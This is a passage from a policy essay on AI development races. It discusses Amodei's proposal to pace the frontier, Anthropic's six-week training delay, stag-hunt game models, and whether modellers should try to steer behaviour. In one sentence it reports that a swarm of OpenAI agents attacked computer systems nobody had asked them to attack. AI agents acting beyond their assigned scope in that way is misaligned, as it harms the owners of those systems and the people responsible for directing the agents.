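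In September Amodei proposed "pacing the frontier". Under his plan, companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, developers in democracies would agree to limit the rate of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) described new commitments from the leaders of several companies. The White House also took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Its accord with AI companies encouraged the use of independent evaluators.

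On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones.

Amodei's stated reasons were mostly technical. In September he said he had changed his mind because AI was playing a growing part in building AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. In November he said Anthropic wanted better security and alignment before training the next generation, and that no incident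 had prompted the delay.

In terms of the stag hunt, these reasons make racing look worse or restraint more useful, so restraint becomes the better choice even for a developer whose beliefs about its rivals have not changed. Experience with real systems seems to have caused the alarm that Armstrong and colleagues tried to raise with a mathematical model in 2013.

Race reasoning is easier to find in the limits Amodei set. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If "a few months" means three, the delay is nearly half of that gap. He said American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considered a full pause "infeasible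 and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he wanted to keep export controls on chips. Anthropic likewise argued in a pair of scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead. Amodei had for some time both worried about a race and supported export controls, telling ChinaTalk that the two "aren't really opposed".

Anthropic also insisted on verification, as a developer would if it feared that its rivals would secretly continue. So race reasoning plausibly shaped how far the company would slow down and on what terms, while events in its own field persuaded it to slow down in the first place. Its leaders could have learned that reasoning from published models or from years of competing with OpenAI.

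Public explanations are incomplete evidence. Lotz notes that the November essay came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when the company had commercial reasons to look careful. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that is well ahead may do best to pause while the one behind races, so self-interest could also explain the delay if Karpf was right about who was winning.

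Meanwhile, the competition continued. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) rejected pacing and agreed with President Trump's social media posts on the subject. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objected that Anthropic was still racing to superintelligence and drawing others into the race. Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

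Race language also proved compatible with diplomacy. In the spring the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. According to Transformer, the *Wall Street Journal* reported at about the same time that the two governments were considering official AI talks led by Bessent. Rivals can easily agree on a hotline because it doesn't require either of them to slow down.

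### Should modellers try to steer?

Amodei already uses one race model to change behaviour on purpose. He encourages a "Race to the Top", in which companies compete to be responsible. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may name the practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false impression of what recruits want.

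Philosophers disagree about whether modellers should seek such effects. According to Fybish and Susnjak, Donal Khosrowi distinguishes two positions. On the mitigation view, modellers should predict how people will respond to a model and correct for it. On the appraisal view, they may count the response among the model's benefits and harms. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because appraisal can undermine a model's credibility and mitigation can discard useful effects.

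Correcting a race model for the public's response also doesn't tell a modeller which forecast to publish, because in a stag hunt either of two opposite forecasts can come true.

The appraisal view became controversial during the Covid-19 pandemic. As Ortmann recounts, van Basshuysen and colleagues argued in 2021 that epidemic models that helped frighten people into avoiding one another might have been useful even though their predictions failed. Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard replied that performativity "is never a legitimate purpose for a model", because scientists would be choosing the outcome for the public while appearing only to report facts.

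Ortmann answers that steering need not involve deceit and is sometimes unavoidable. If every option open to scientists will push people one way or another, they have to pick one and be able to justify it. This seems right for stag hunts, where an author who keeps quiet leaves people with the expectations they already have. But it does not permit an author to invent payoffs that make restraint look better than it is. Winsberg and Harvard's objection applies fully to that, and officials who discovered the deception would have reason to distrust the next warning.

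van Basshuysen, in *Performative Power in Science*, shifts the question from whether a model has effects to how much power it has. That power depends on how many people the model reaches, whether they accept it and whether it matters to them. The danger, on this account, is a weak model with a great deal of influence and no competitors. Authors should answer for the quality of their work and try to avoid very harmful effects, while society as a whole shares responsibility for how much influence the work gets. A race model from RAND would then deserve more scrutiny than the same equations in an obscure journal. Having more models to choose from would not cure legitimation, though, because an official who has already decided could pick the one that agrees.

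### Four options for authors

| Option | What it could achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | Stops one gloomy forecast from spreading | Others can reach the same result |
| State when racing stops being the best choice | Lets readers check whether their own situation qualifies | Summaries leave the conditions out |
| Publish the restraint equilibrium beside the racing one | Shows that restraint can be stable | Readers may misjudge how likely each is |
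| Check later how people used the work | Reveals misuse and provides evidence | Comes after any harm |

Withholding most race models is hard to justify. Van Basshuysen points out that other researchers can replicate an unpublished prediction and so bring about the effects its author hoped to avoid. Many of the formal models also support restraint, so withholding them would leave the public discussion to the companies and lobbyists who use race slogans. The case for withholding a model is strongest when its forecast is pessimistic and based on guesses about the payoffs.

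Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries will have reason to accelerate until they design ways to coordinate, based on common knowledge of the global risks. Stating this condition helps officials distinguish the dangers of the technology itself from those created by incentives, which agreements could change. But readers can miss the condition, because the paper's title calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma and many people will read no further. The model also assumes that both countries see the same benefits and risks, so it cannot show what happens when one government misjudges how frightened the other is.

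Publishing both equilibria is fairer than publishing only the race, but it isn't neutral, because a reader who sees two possible outcomes may treat them as equally likely. In the stag hunt with a threshold of two-thirds, that reader would race, because restraint would be worth 2 and racing 2.5. With the payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*, where the threshold is one in nine, the same reader would hold back. Authors should therefore also publish the threshold and say what evidence should change a reader's estimate of the chance that a rival will hold back, such as reports from independent evaluators inside the rival's laboratory.

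Checking a model's influence after publication requires few resources, and authors could begin before publication. They could ask officials how likely they think a rival is to hold back and what policy they would advise, brief a randomly chosen half on the model, and ask everyone the same questions a few months later. The comparison would directly test whether the model changed officials' expectations and whether that led to different advice. Officials who knew the study's purpose might answer more cautiously than they would advise a minister, so the authors would also need to check what the officials later wrote.
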